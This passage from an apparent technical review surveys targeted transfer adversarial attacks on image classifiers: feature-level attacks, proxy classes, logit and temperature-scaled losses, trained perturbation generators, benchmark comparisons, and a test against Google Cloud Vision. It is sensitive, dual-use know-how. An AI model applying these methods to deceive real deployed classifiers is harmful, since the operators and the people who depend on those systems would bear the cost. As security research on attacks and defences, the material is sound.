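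The way they set the target supports this. To make the victim answer "bird", they picked one of the bird species in that class at random, such as the robin, and targeted it on the surrogate. The cross-entropy loss is lower when the image looks like a robin rather than a chickadee, but the victim puts both in the same class. An auxiliary classifier for robins would probably depend less on this distinction. It is trained to separate robins from images of all 999 other classes, few of which are birds, so it mostly learns what distinguishes robins from unrelated things.

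The surrogate in this row was trained on all the photographs used to train the victim, but it did worse than the surrogate trained on A, which used none of them. Similar classes may therefore matter more than shared photographs. Tuning could explain part of the difference. For the surrogates trained on A and B, the researchers searched for new layers and increased the cross-entropy weight tenfold, but for the surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, they kept the settings from the main experiment.

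Attacks from a surrogate with few classes to a victim with 1,000 succeeded least often. These figures understate the attacks' success, because an attack aimed at "dog" counted only if the victim named one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class, although ImageNet has more than 100 breeds. Attacks succeeded about twice as often with dataset C as with A, which Inkawhich and colleagues attribute to C's larger size. C also contains different classes, so the test does not isolate the effect of size.

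In the published version of the paper, Inkawhich and colleagues warn that companies that offer classifiers online may get a false sense of security from keeping their training data secret and limiting the rate of queries.

### Models that share no classes

A reviewer of the multi-layer paper by Inkawhich and colleagues had asked for a harder test in which the two models share no labels. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues ran one the next year in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…* (2021). They first had to solve a new problem, since an attacker cannot raise the probability of a class that the surrogate lacks.

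The attacker instead aims at a proxy, a class that the surrogate has and that the victim tends to confuse with the target. To find proxies, the attacker runs ordinary photographs from the surrogate's classes through the victim and records its predictions. If a victim with no lizard class classifies most lizards as snakes, then "lizard" is a promising proxy for "snake". The attack then raises the probability of "lizard" in the surrogate's features.

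This step requires queries, which the usual threat model forbids. The attacker needs only the victim's predicted classes and can collect them before computing any perturbation. The number of queries can still be large. For one of the tests below, the researchers used all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. But the matches were mostly intuitive and hardly varied with the victim's architecture, so an attacker might guess them or find them on a different network trained on similar data.

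Inkawhich and colleagues built two tests from 30 broad ImageNet classes, half for the surrogates and half for the victims. In the first test, the two halves had related classes, such as house cats and big cats. In the second, the surrogates' half had all the dogs, and the victims' half had all the cats and road vehicles. The attack used four layers of a ResNet-50 and four of a DenseNet-121 together, without the cross-entropy term. The researchers averaged the results over six victims, and each victim's figure came from about 3,300 images.

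| Test | Proxy → target | Momentum | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related classes | Spaniel → any dog | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| | Small vehicle → large vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| | Lizard → snake | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| | Insect → beetle | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| | Spider → beetle | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| | Boat → large vehicle | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Less related classes | Train → large vehicle | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| | Insect → spider | 7.0% | 44.4% |
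| | Fruit → fungus | 2.2% | 5.6% |

The result for dogs is slightly generous because the victims had two dog classes and either one counted.

All of these proxies matched their targets strongly, but some hardly worked. Small-vehicle features led the victims to predict "large vehicle" in 65.3% of cases, but boat features did so in only 2.1%, even though the boat attack caused errors on about 60% of images. A victim may label a photograph of a boat "large vehicle" because no other class fits better, but faint boat features added to a photograph of a monkey might not be enough to change the prediction to "large vehicle".

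The attack's success also depended on what the starting photograph showed. When the target was "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of photographs of monkeys but only 32% of photographs of clothing. The starting class that was easiest to attack varied with the target.

The third test transferred the attack from ImageNet to Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. The attack used three surrogates, and the researchers chose 20 promising pairs of proxy and target. Eight pairs had nearly identical names in both datasets, such as "shoe shop", and the attack averaged 44% targeted success on these. It averaged 26% on the other 12 and did best on the target "campsite", where it reached 59.5% using "mountain tent" as the proxy. The momentum attack averaged 2 to 3% on both groups.

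Targeted transfer between models with no shared classes is possible, but mainly for targets with a good proxy. The researchers selected pairs that looked promising, whereas the main ImageNet experiment drew its targets at random, so high figures here do not mean that an attacker can reach an arbitrary class.

### Using the perturbation to start a query attack

If the attacker can send some queries for each image, a transfer attack can provide a starting direction for a query attack. The query attack that Inkawhich and colleagues used estimates the victim's gradient by changing the image slightly in random directions and observing how the output changes. Starting from the transfer direction improves this estimate. The researchers ran ten steps on the surrogate alone, followed by five steps that combined the surrogate's direction with the victim's outputs.

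When FDA(5)+xent was transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 100 queries raised its targeted success from 57.9% to 70.5%, and 2,000 queries raised it to 92.9%. Success against MobileNetV2, a difficult victim, rose from 22.9% to 85.5%. With the momentum attack as the starting point instead, 2,000 queries raised success against DenseNet-121 from 3.0% to only 14.9%.

Part of this large gap probably arises because only five steps with queries leave little time to recover from a bad start. In the 2021 tests on models without shared classes, the query phase continued until it succeeded or had used 5,000 queries. For the target "snake", the momentum attack was clearly useful, though less so than the feature attack. With 1,000 queries, the success rate was 41% with no transfer attack, 61% after the momentum attack and 86% after the feature attack.

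### Comparing features without their positions

Gao and colleagues argued that the Activation Attack was weak because it used Euclidean distance, which compares the two feature maps position by position. Moving a cat from the left of a photograph to the right changes the feature maps, even though the photograph still shows a cat.

This can be misleading. For example, a filter might respond to the target object and produce a grid of only four numbers, which forms one channel of the feature map.

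| Image | Channel values | Euclidean distance to the target photograph | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target photograph, object on the right | (0, 0, 0, 8) | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Same object on the left | (8, 0, 0, 0) | about 11.3 | 2 | 12 |
| Weak response everywhere | (2, 2, 2, 2) | about 6.9 | 2 | 0 |

By Euclidean distance, the image with no clear object is closer to the target than the image with the right object in the wrong place. An attack that minimises this distance has to use part of its budget to move responses to the right positions. The mean and variance of the responses are the same wherever the object appears.

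The Activation Attack makes the problem worse by choosing the candidate photograph whose features are furthest from those of the source image. Gao and colleagues argue that if the source has a cat on the left and the target class is "dog", this rule tends to pick a photograph with the dog on the right.

Their simpler method, the Global-wise Alignment Attack, matches the mean and variance of each channel:

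$$J = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert + \lVert v_S - v_T \rVert .$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $v_S$ list the means and variances of all channels for the altered image, and $\mu_T$ and $v_T$ list them for the target photograph.

The Pair-wise Alignment Attack compares more than these two numbers per channel. It treats each position in the feature map as one sample, consisting of the values of all channels at that position. The altered image provides samples $s_1, \dots, s_M$ and the target photograph $t_1, \dots, t_M$. The attack minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution:

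$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j) .$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two samples are. The formula compares every position with every other, so rearranging the positions doesn't change the result. These pairwise comparisons make it slower than matching means and variances. A 14 by 14 feature map has 196 samples, so each sum has 38,416 terms.

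The kernel determines what the attack matches. With the linear kernel $k(s,t) = s^\top t$, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the average samples, so the attack matches only the channel means. The polynomial kernel $(s^\top t)^2$ matches the average product of every pair of channels, which measures which features occur at the same place. The Gaussian kernel is sensitive to any difference between the two distributions.

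### What statistic alignment gained

Gao and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of about 18 and 20 steps. They used each of four networks as the surrogate for attacking the other three, which gives 12 surrogate-victim pairings. The table shows targeted success for random target classes.

| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG19 → DenseNet-121 | Average of 12 pairings |
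|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 3.96% | 2.44% | 1.16% | 1.3% |
| Activation | 1.96% | 1.78% | 0.38% | 0.7% |
| Means and variances | 3.92% | 4.22% | 0.72% | 1.5% |
| Polynomial kernel | 7.36% | 6.08% | 1.00% | 2.4% |

The polynomial kernel's average success rate is more than three times the Activation Attack's. The linear kernel, which matches only the means, averages 1.3%, about twice the Activation Attack's rate. Ignoring positions therefore seems to help by itself, and recording which features occur together helps further. The Gaussian kernel, which compares the distributions most completely, did worse than the polynomial kernel in every pairing.

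The gains are small in absolute terms. Gao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 6.92 points over earlier attacks, but that is the gap between their best result and the weakest baseline, an attack designed for defended victim models that reached only 0.44%. Their lead over the momentum attack in the same pairing is 3.4 points. The momentum attack slightly outperformed the polynomial kernel in all three pairings with VGG19 as the surrogate.

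Which attack is better also depends on the target class. Gao and colleagues ranked the classes for each image by the probability that a network gave them and aimed at classes of different ranks. These are the results from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50:

| Rank of the target class | 2nd | 10th | 100th | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 52.8% | 23.6% | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Polynomial kernel | 38.0% | 21.1% | 11.2% | 5.1% | 1.7% |

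The momentum attack succeeds more often when the target is one of the most plausible wrong classes, and feature matching succeeds more often when the target is a distant class. Gao and colleagues leave the reason open. Different networks may agree on which classes border the correct one, so that pushing the surrogate's output over the nearest border also works on the victim. To reach a distant class, the image may need features like those of that class. The target's rank changes the success rate far more than the choice of attack does, so it is risky to compare papers that choose their targets differently.

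Gao and colleagues did not test their methods against FDA. Between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, single-layer FDA had reached 19 to 31%, compared with 6 to 7% for the polynomial kernel. FDA's results were for random targets, with a slightly smaller budget and half as many steps. The photographs and other settings also differ, but the gap is large, probably partly because the alignment attack still represents the target class with a single photograph and so matches the statistics of its background too.

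## The 2021 re-evaluation: more iterations and a simpler loss

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers mostly compared feature attacks with output-layer attacks that ran for only ten or twenty steps. At NeurIPS 2021, Zhao and colleagues argued that such short runs made output-layer attacks look much weaker than they are. With random image resizing, 300 steps and a different loss, their output-layer attack reached 72.5% targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The momentum attack had reached 3.0% between the same two architectures in the multi-layer study by Inkawhich and colleagues.

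### Attacks that had not converged

An iterative attack has converged when further steps no longer raise its success rate. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, and researchers had used similarly short runs for targeted ones. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. They argued that comparing attacks before they converge can mislead, and that a real attacker has little reason to stop early. On one GPU, 300 steps took about three seconds per image.

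The re-evaluation used 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, each with a preset target class. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 2, and combined momentum with random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table shows targeted success after 20, 100 and 300 steps for the usual cross-entropy loss and for the logit loss, which is the negative of the target class's logit.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy: 20 / 100 / 300 steps | Logit loss: 20 / 100 / 300 steps |
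|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| VGG16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2% |
| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9% | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3% |

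In the first row, the two losses differ by 2.4 points after 20 steps and by almost 30 points after 300, so a 20-step test would have missed most of the difference.

A short test can also reverse the ranking of two losses. Zhao and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once, some of them similar to the victim. After 20 steps, Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed to strengthen the gradient as the attack proceeds, averaged 56.8%, ahead of cross-entropy at 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led, 87.7% to 84.4%.

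Even with more iterations, success stayed below 10% when Inception v3 was the victim. VGG16 remained a poor surrogate, and attacks that used it with cross-entropy loss did not improve with the extra iterations.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that earlier work had overlooked how well simple attacks perform with enough steps. However, the winning team of the 2018 contest had already found that attacks with random resizing kept improving for up to 1,000 steps.

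### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's logit for class $j$ and $p_j$ the corresponding probability. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the target class's logit are

$$\frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J_{logit}}{\partial z_{y^*}} = -1 .$$

When the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.5, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit is −0.5. At a probability of 0.99, it is only −0.01. The gradient of the logit loss is −1 in both cases. Because the target probability approaches 1 early in the attack, Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack soon stops making progress with cross-entropy but continues to improve with the logit loss.

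This explanation seems incomplete, because the momentum attack divides each gradient by its own size and then uses only the signs of the running sum. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.5 and its two rivals have 0.4 and 0.1. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the three logits is (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the probabilities become 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, the gradient shrinks to (−0.01, 0.008, 0.002) but points in the same direction, so after rescaling the two have the same effect on the logits. Fading alone would matter if an implementation added up the gradients without rescaling them, because the large early ones would dominate the sum.

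The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. In this example, the logit loss has a gradient of (−1, 0, 0) and only raises the target's logit, while cross-entropy also lowers the rivals' logits, mainly that of the strongest. In their preprint, Zhao and colleagues also tested the C&W loss, an older logit-based loss that suppresses other classes too. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it did about 20% worse on average than the logit loss. They suggest that suppressing the other classes is unnecessary and may keep the target's logit from rising as far.

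### Random resizing and gradient smoothing

At each step, the diverse-input method (DI) resizes and pads the image with a set probability before passing it to the surrogate, drawing new random values each time. The perturbation must therefore work at many sizes and positions, which makes it harder for the perturbation to rely on details specific to the surrogate.

The translation-invariant method (TI) was designed to make a perturbation work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a separate gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so the attacker approximates the average of these gradients by blurring one gradient with a fixed kernel. This blur is the low-pass filter described earlier.

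Zhao and colleagues tested these methods separately and together with the cross-entropy loss. DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while TI or momentum alone barely improved on the basic attack. All three together worked best. They suggest that DI works better because its transformations change from step to step, while TI uses the same kernel throughout. They think momentum steadies the direction of the attack but does not make it more accurate.

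The small effect of TI in this study does not rule out a benefit from stronger smoothing or from other surrogates. The team that greatly raised targeted success by blurring the gradient in the 2018 contest used mostly adversarially trained surrogates, whereas Zhao and colleagues used ordinary networks. Zhao and colleagues also chose a small kernel, following earlier advice for undefended victims.

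Later work found image transformations even more important. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *S4ST* that specialised losses fail without them. They compared 12 basic transformations, and simple scaling helped targeted transfer most. Their explanation is that most vision models are trained on randomly rescaled images and so learn to recognise objects at many sizes. A perturbation that still works after scaling on the surrogate would then exploit something the two models share.

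Their own attack, built around scaling, averaged 83.0% targeted success, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier transformation method. They ran it for 900 steps because attacks with strong transformations still improved a lot after 300. The number of steps an attack needs therefore depends on its transformations, and 300 is not enough for every method.

### Direct comparisons with TTP and the multi-layer feature attack

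Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with two methods that require training for each target class. One was TTP, which trains a network to generate perturbations. They ran the comparison on ten target classes, first with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and then with four ResNets of different depths. TTP used the same surrogates to train its generators.

| Perturbation budget | Attack | One surrogate → DenseNet-121 | One surrogate → VGG16 | Four surrogates → DenseNet-121 | Four surrogates → VGG16 |
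|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP beats the logit attack by 4 to 6 points with one surrogate and a budget of 16. With four surrogates, the logit attack does better, and its lead on DenseNet-121 grows to 29 points when the budget is cut to 8. Zhao and colleagues think this is because TTP relies on drawing visible patterns of the target class, and a small budget limits those patterns.

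A later comparison found a similar dependence on the budget. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) added a fine-tuning stage to the logit attack and tested it on ten targets, with ResNet-50 as the source model. On DenseNet-121, the attack was about level with TTP at a budget of 16 (78.8% against 79.5%) and ahead at a budget of 8 (44.8% against 38.6%). At the larger budget, however, TTP led by almost 6 percentage points on average across three victim models.

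The other comparison was with the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack, FDA(4)+xent. Its code was not available, so Zhao and colleagues could only repeat its test with images that started as random noise and could be changed without limit. Each result is an average over 4,000 images after 200 steps, without momentum. The plain attack in the table comes from the original study by Inkawhich and colleagues.

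| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain output-layer attack | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA(4)+xent | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy with DI and TI | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Po+Trip with DI and TI | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit with DI and TI | 84.1% | 74.2% |

All three output-layer attacks with transformations beat the feature attack. The plain attack also ran for 200 steps, so extra steps cannot explain the increase from 10.1% to 69.3%. Most of the increase probably comes from DI, because TI alone had little effect.

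Neither study tested the feature attack with such transformations. The comparison shows that strong transfer does not require compute-intensive auxiliary classifiers, but it does not show that a feature loss is worse than an output loss under equal conditions. The comparison also allowed unlimited changes to the images, which a person would easily notice.

### Why 57.9% and 72.5% are not a fair contest

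The best-known figures for the two approaches come from very different tests, although both transfer attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with a perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 2.

| | Multi-layer feature attack | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 57.9% | 72.5% |
| Steps | 10 | 300 |
| Images | 15,000 validation photographs that both networks classify correctly | 1,000 contest images |
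| Target classes | Five random classes per photograph | One preset class per image |
| Random resizing and gradient smoothing | No | Yes |
| Additional training | An auxiliary classifier for each target class and layer | None |

The logit attack also ran for thirty times as many steps and used resizing, so the 14.6-point gap cannot be attributed to the loss. Comparing short runs would instead favor the feature attack, because the logit attack reached only 29.3% after 20 steps, about half of what the feature attack reached after ten. The attacks were also tested on different images, which could have favored either one.

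A fair test would run the feature attack and the logit attack on the same images and targets, with the same transformations, until both stop improving. The feature attack might gain less from extra steps than the logit attack did, because its auxiliary classifiers also use a form of cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as their predictions approach certainty. Replacing their probabilities with raw scores might help, as it did at the output.

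### The logit margin

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined why the logit loss beats cross-entropy by so much. They tracked the margin between the target's logit and those of other classes for 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and then stopped growing, after which the logits of the target and the highest-scoring other classes fell together. The margin kept growing under the logit loss.

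With only two classes, the target's probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$. A margin of 6 gives 99.8%, so increasing it further barely lowers the cross-entropy loss. Weng and colleagues' simplest remedy is to divide all logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities. With $T=5$, a margin of 6 gives only about 77%, and reaching 99.8% takes a margin of 30.

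The table shows targeted success on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps. A temperature of 1 is ordinary cross-entropy.

| Surrogate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| VGG16 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 13.8% | 13.9% |

The results approach those of the logit loss as the temperature rises, and Weng and colleagues also derived this mathematically. At a very high temperature, all classes have nearly equal probabilities. The attack then pushes each non-target class down only slightly, and these small pushes nearly cancel out in the network's last layer, leaving the push towards the target.

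Temperature also changes the gradient's direction, which may explain why it helps an attack that ignores the gradient's size. In the earlier three-class example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002 become about 0.60, 0.23 and 0.17 at $T=5$. The strongest rival then receives 57% of the downward push instead of 80%. With ResNet-50, spreading the push over more rivals seems to work better than concentrating it on one or not pushing them down at all, as with the logit loss.

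The best temperature depends on the surrogate, so Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. This needs no tuning and keeps the target's probability below about 73%. This version reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 and 14.5% from VGG16. A third version maximises the cosine similarity between the image's final features and the target class's weights. It reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 but only 0.5% from VGG16, which they could not explain.

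*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) traced the need for different settings partly to the spread of the logits, which varies between networks. Its method scales the logits using that spread and the gap between the highest logit and the average logit.

A better loss can also help attacks that train a generator. In the 2023 study, Weng and colleagues trained generators with cross-entropy at $T=5$ instead of TTP's own loss, and targeted success on DenseNet-121 rose from 81.6% to 90.6%. TTP's weaker results therefore do not necessarily reflect a limit of generators.

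### Distant targets and a commercial service

Zhao and colleagues also varied how plausible the target class was for the original image. A rank of 2 means that the target was the network's second most likely class.

| Rank of the target class | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

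Cross-entropy does better than the simpler loss on the most plausible target, but it falls further behind as targets become less plausible, until the gap levels off at about 28 points. Gao and colleagues had found a similar reversal between the momentum attack and feature matching. An attack can therefore do well on less plausible targets without using intermediate features.

The reversal is less certain than the logit attack's advantage on distant classes. Weng and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 and got almost the same figures for the logit loss, but cross-entropy reached only 77.4% at rank 2 and 7.0% at rank 1,000. Their cross-entropy figure at rank 500 was 23.7%, also well below the 42.7% they reported for the dataset's preset targets, so the two tests may have used different settings.

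Zhao and colleagues then attacked the commercial service Google Cloud Vision with images computed in 300 steps on four surrogate networks together. They counted an attack as successful if any label the service returned matched the target or was close in meaning. The logit attack succeeded on 18 of 100 images and cross-entropy on 7, although each removed the correct label from 51.

### A benchmark under common settings

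The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes several targeted attacks that use ResNet-50 as the source model, each run for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16. It uses the same 1,000 contest images as Zhao and colleagues, resized to 224 pixels. The attacks are tested on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) and five defences.

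The averages below exclude the surrogate model, which the benchmark's published averages include. Feature-space fine-tuning strengthens the target class's features in a middle layer and weakens those of the original class.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG16 | Inception v3 | Average of 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
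| Logit calibration | 56.5% | 21.9% | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 11.2% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 32.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on logits. Their results support this for Clean Feature Mixup but not for feature-space fine-tuning, which on average does worse than the logit attack. Clean Feature Mixup disturbs the surrogate's features during the attack, so its success does not show that a feature loss is better than an output loss.

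The logit attack's 22.8% on VGG16 is also far below the 62.7% that Zhao and colleagues reported. The benchmark builds new losses on the plain momentum attack by default and does not combine methods from different categories, so the logit attack may have run without random resizing. Wang and colleagues also recommend newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. Using these weights for the surrogate could explain why the attack often failed even on ResNet-50 itself. Common settings can put a method at a disadvantage if they leave out a component it depends on.

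L2T, an image transformation designed for untargeted attacks, had the highest average in the benchmark's targeted tests, at 53% over the 12 victims. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which attacks many regions of the image at once, averaged 36%, also more than any method in the table. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing such methods directly with new losses, because an attacker can use both. On the adversarially trained victim, no loss or feature method in the table exceeded 0.2%.

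## Trained generators and the LFAA frequency attack, 2021 to 2023

The logit attack computes a new perturbation for every photograph over hundreds of steps. A generator attack does most of this computation during training. It trains a neural network, the generator, to alter photographs so that classifiers assign them to the target class, and the trained generator needs only one pass per image. Wujunde's starfish attack already used such a network in 2019. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four generator attacks for ImageNet classes: TTP, C-GSP, TTAA and LFAA. LFAA, short for "low-frequency adversarial attack", uses the low frequencies of the photograph but does not limit the perturbation to them.

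### How a generator learns a class

The attacker freezes the surrogate's weights and feeds ordinary photographs to the generator $G$. A projection step keeps the generator's changes within the budget, and the surrogate classifies the altered photographs. The attacker then follows the gradient of the loss back through the surrogate into the generator and adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$. In the simplest case, the training objective is

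$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ J(x + G_\theta(x), y^*) \big],$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training photographs.

This average is the main difference from an iterative attack. An iterative attack can exploit quirks of a single photograph and the surrogate model, whereas a generator uses the same weights for thousands of photographs, so it tends to learn patterns that suggest the target class on almost any background.

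Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, tested whether the patterns represent the class. They took 1,000 perturbations from their generator, stretched each from ±16 to the full range of pixel values, and fed them to other networks without the photographs. Three networks gave the target class an average probability of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from the momentum attack.

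A generator trained with cross-entropy doesn't need photographs selected for the target class. It learns about a target class, such as fire trucks, from the surrogate's gradients, and the training photographs mainly supply variety. Yang and colleagues ran one test with Inception v3 as the surrogate and DenseNet-201 as the network under attack. The success rate was 79.9% after training on ImageNet, 70.3% after training on everyday scenes from MS-COCO and 60.4% after training on comics. The ImageNet set was also by far the largest, which may explain part of its lead. Training on random noise gave poor results even on the surrogate.

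### TTP: imitating photographs of the target class

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argued that class boundaries vary too much between networks to guide a generator well. Their attack, TTP, instead trains the generator to perturb images so that the surrogate responds to them as it does to real photographs of the target class. Training uses 50,000 photographs of any kind and 1,300 of the target class.

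Let $p$ be the surrogate's probabilities for an altered photograph and $q$ its probabilities for a photograph of the target class. The main loss adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) + D_{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p).$$

Suppose the surrogate gives a real fire truck a probability of 0.90 for "fire truck", 0.09 for "tow truck" and 0.01 for all other classes combined. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the altered photograph's "fire truck" probability towards 1, whereas TTP's loss for this pair is lowest when the altered photograph gets the same probabilities as the real fire truck. Over many pairs, the generator learns how the surrogate typically responds to fire trucks, including which other classes they resemble.

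Naseer and colleagues describe TTP as matching distributions in the surrogate's feature space. For a surrogate trained on labelled images, however, these "features" are its 1,000 class scores, so TTP attacks the output layer, although it uses the scores differently from cross-entropy. The same loss also works on a surrogate trained without labels, which has no class scores, so TTP attacks its final features instead.

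The objective has two further terms. The first applies the matching loss to copies of the photographs, which TTP rotates, crops, flips or recolours before altering them. The second matches neighbourhoods, meaning how similar the images in a batch are to one another. TTP computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for each altered photograph and each altered copy, and does the same for pairs of target-class photographs. It then converts each row of similarities into probabilities and penalises the difference between the two sets. If photographs of a target class such as fire trucks produce similar outputs, the altered photographs should too.

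With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG16 as the victim, the transformed copies raised average success over ten classes from 63.5% to 78.8%, and success for "hippopotamus" from 43.9% to 94.9%.

Naseer and colleagues compared TTP with Inkawhich and colleagues' feature attacks, using the same ten target classes as the first Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) paper. CDA is an earlier generator attack by mostly the same team as TTP.

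| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG19 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| FDA, one layer | 21.0% | 34.0% | 2.1% |
| FDA, several layers | 48.3% | 48.3% | 5.4% |
| CDA | 75.7% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| TTP | 84.4% | 69.6% | 47.1% |

The gain is largest with VGG19, which had been a poor surrogate for every attack on ImageNet. The feature attacks ran at their default settings, with few steps and no random resizing, so the table probably understates how well they work. But CDA also beats them in every column, so much of the improvement came from training a generator, and TTP's losses added more.

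In a test with 100 classes, TTP reached 77.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 81.6% for ten classes under the same protocol, so the ten classes were not unusually easy. Success varied far more between individual classes. On VGG16, it ranged from 56.7% for "grey owl" to 94.9% for "hippopotamus", so an average over three or four classes depends heavily on which ones the researchers pick.

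Adversarial training still protected victim models well. With a budget of 16, TTP succeeded 4.6% and 0.6% of the time against two ResNet-50 models trained on small per-pixel perturbations.

### C-GSP: one generator for many classes

TTP needs a separate generator for each pair of surrogate model and target class. Training one takes 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and their transformed copies, or about two million gradient computations. A 300-step attack could perturb roughly 6,700 images with the same number of computations. Training generators for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one surrogate would take about two billion.

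Yang and colleagues reduced the training needed by giving the generator the target class as a second input. In their attack, C-GSP, a small network turns the class into a vector, and the generator attaches that vector to every position of the image's internal feature map. The generator is trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the same weights can produce a viaduct pattern or a fire-truck pattern, depending on the class.

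C-GSP also changes how the generator respects the budget. If $f$ is the generator's raw output, the perturbation is

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(f).$$

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by the budget keeps each pixel's change within the limit. With a budget of 16, a raw output of 0.5 becomes about 7.4 and an output of 3 becomes about 15.9. Clipping would leave any value up to 16 unchanged and cut a value of 40 to 16. The gradient of clipping is zero beyond the limit, so the generator would receive no signal to change that pixel, while the gradient of the tangent becomes small but never reaches zero.

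A single generator does worse as the number of classes grows and when its classes resemble one another. Yang and colleagues therefore covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 20 generators, each trained on 50 classes. They represented each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer and used a sampling method that favours dissimilar classes within each group. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the 20 generators averaged 29.1% over six ordinary victims, compared with 2.0% for the logit attack. This baseline is plausible, since *Everywhere Attack* later found similarly low rates for the logit attack from the same surrogate, 2.2 to 3.6% on three other convolutional networks.

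It is less clear whether C-GSP matches TTP. In Yang and colleagues' test, with eight classes and Inception v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP beat TTP on all six victim models, averaging 51.1% to TTP's 46.0%. In a ten-class test in *Everywhere Attack*, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP beat C-GSP on all four victim models, averaging 59.8% to C-GSP's 47.3%. The studies used different surrogates and classes, and each group trained its own C-GSP generator.

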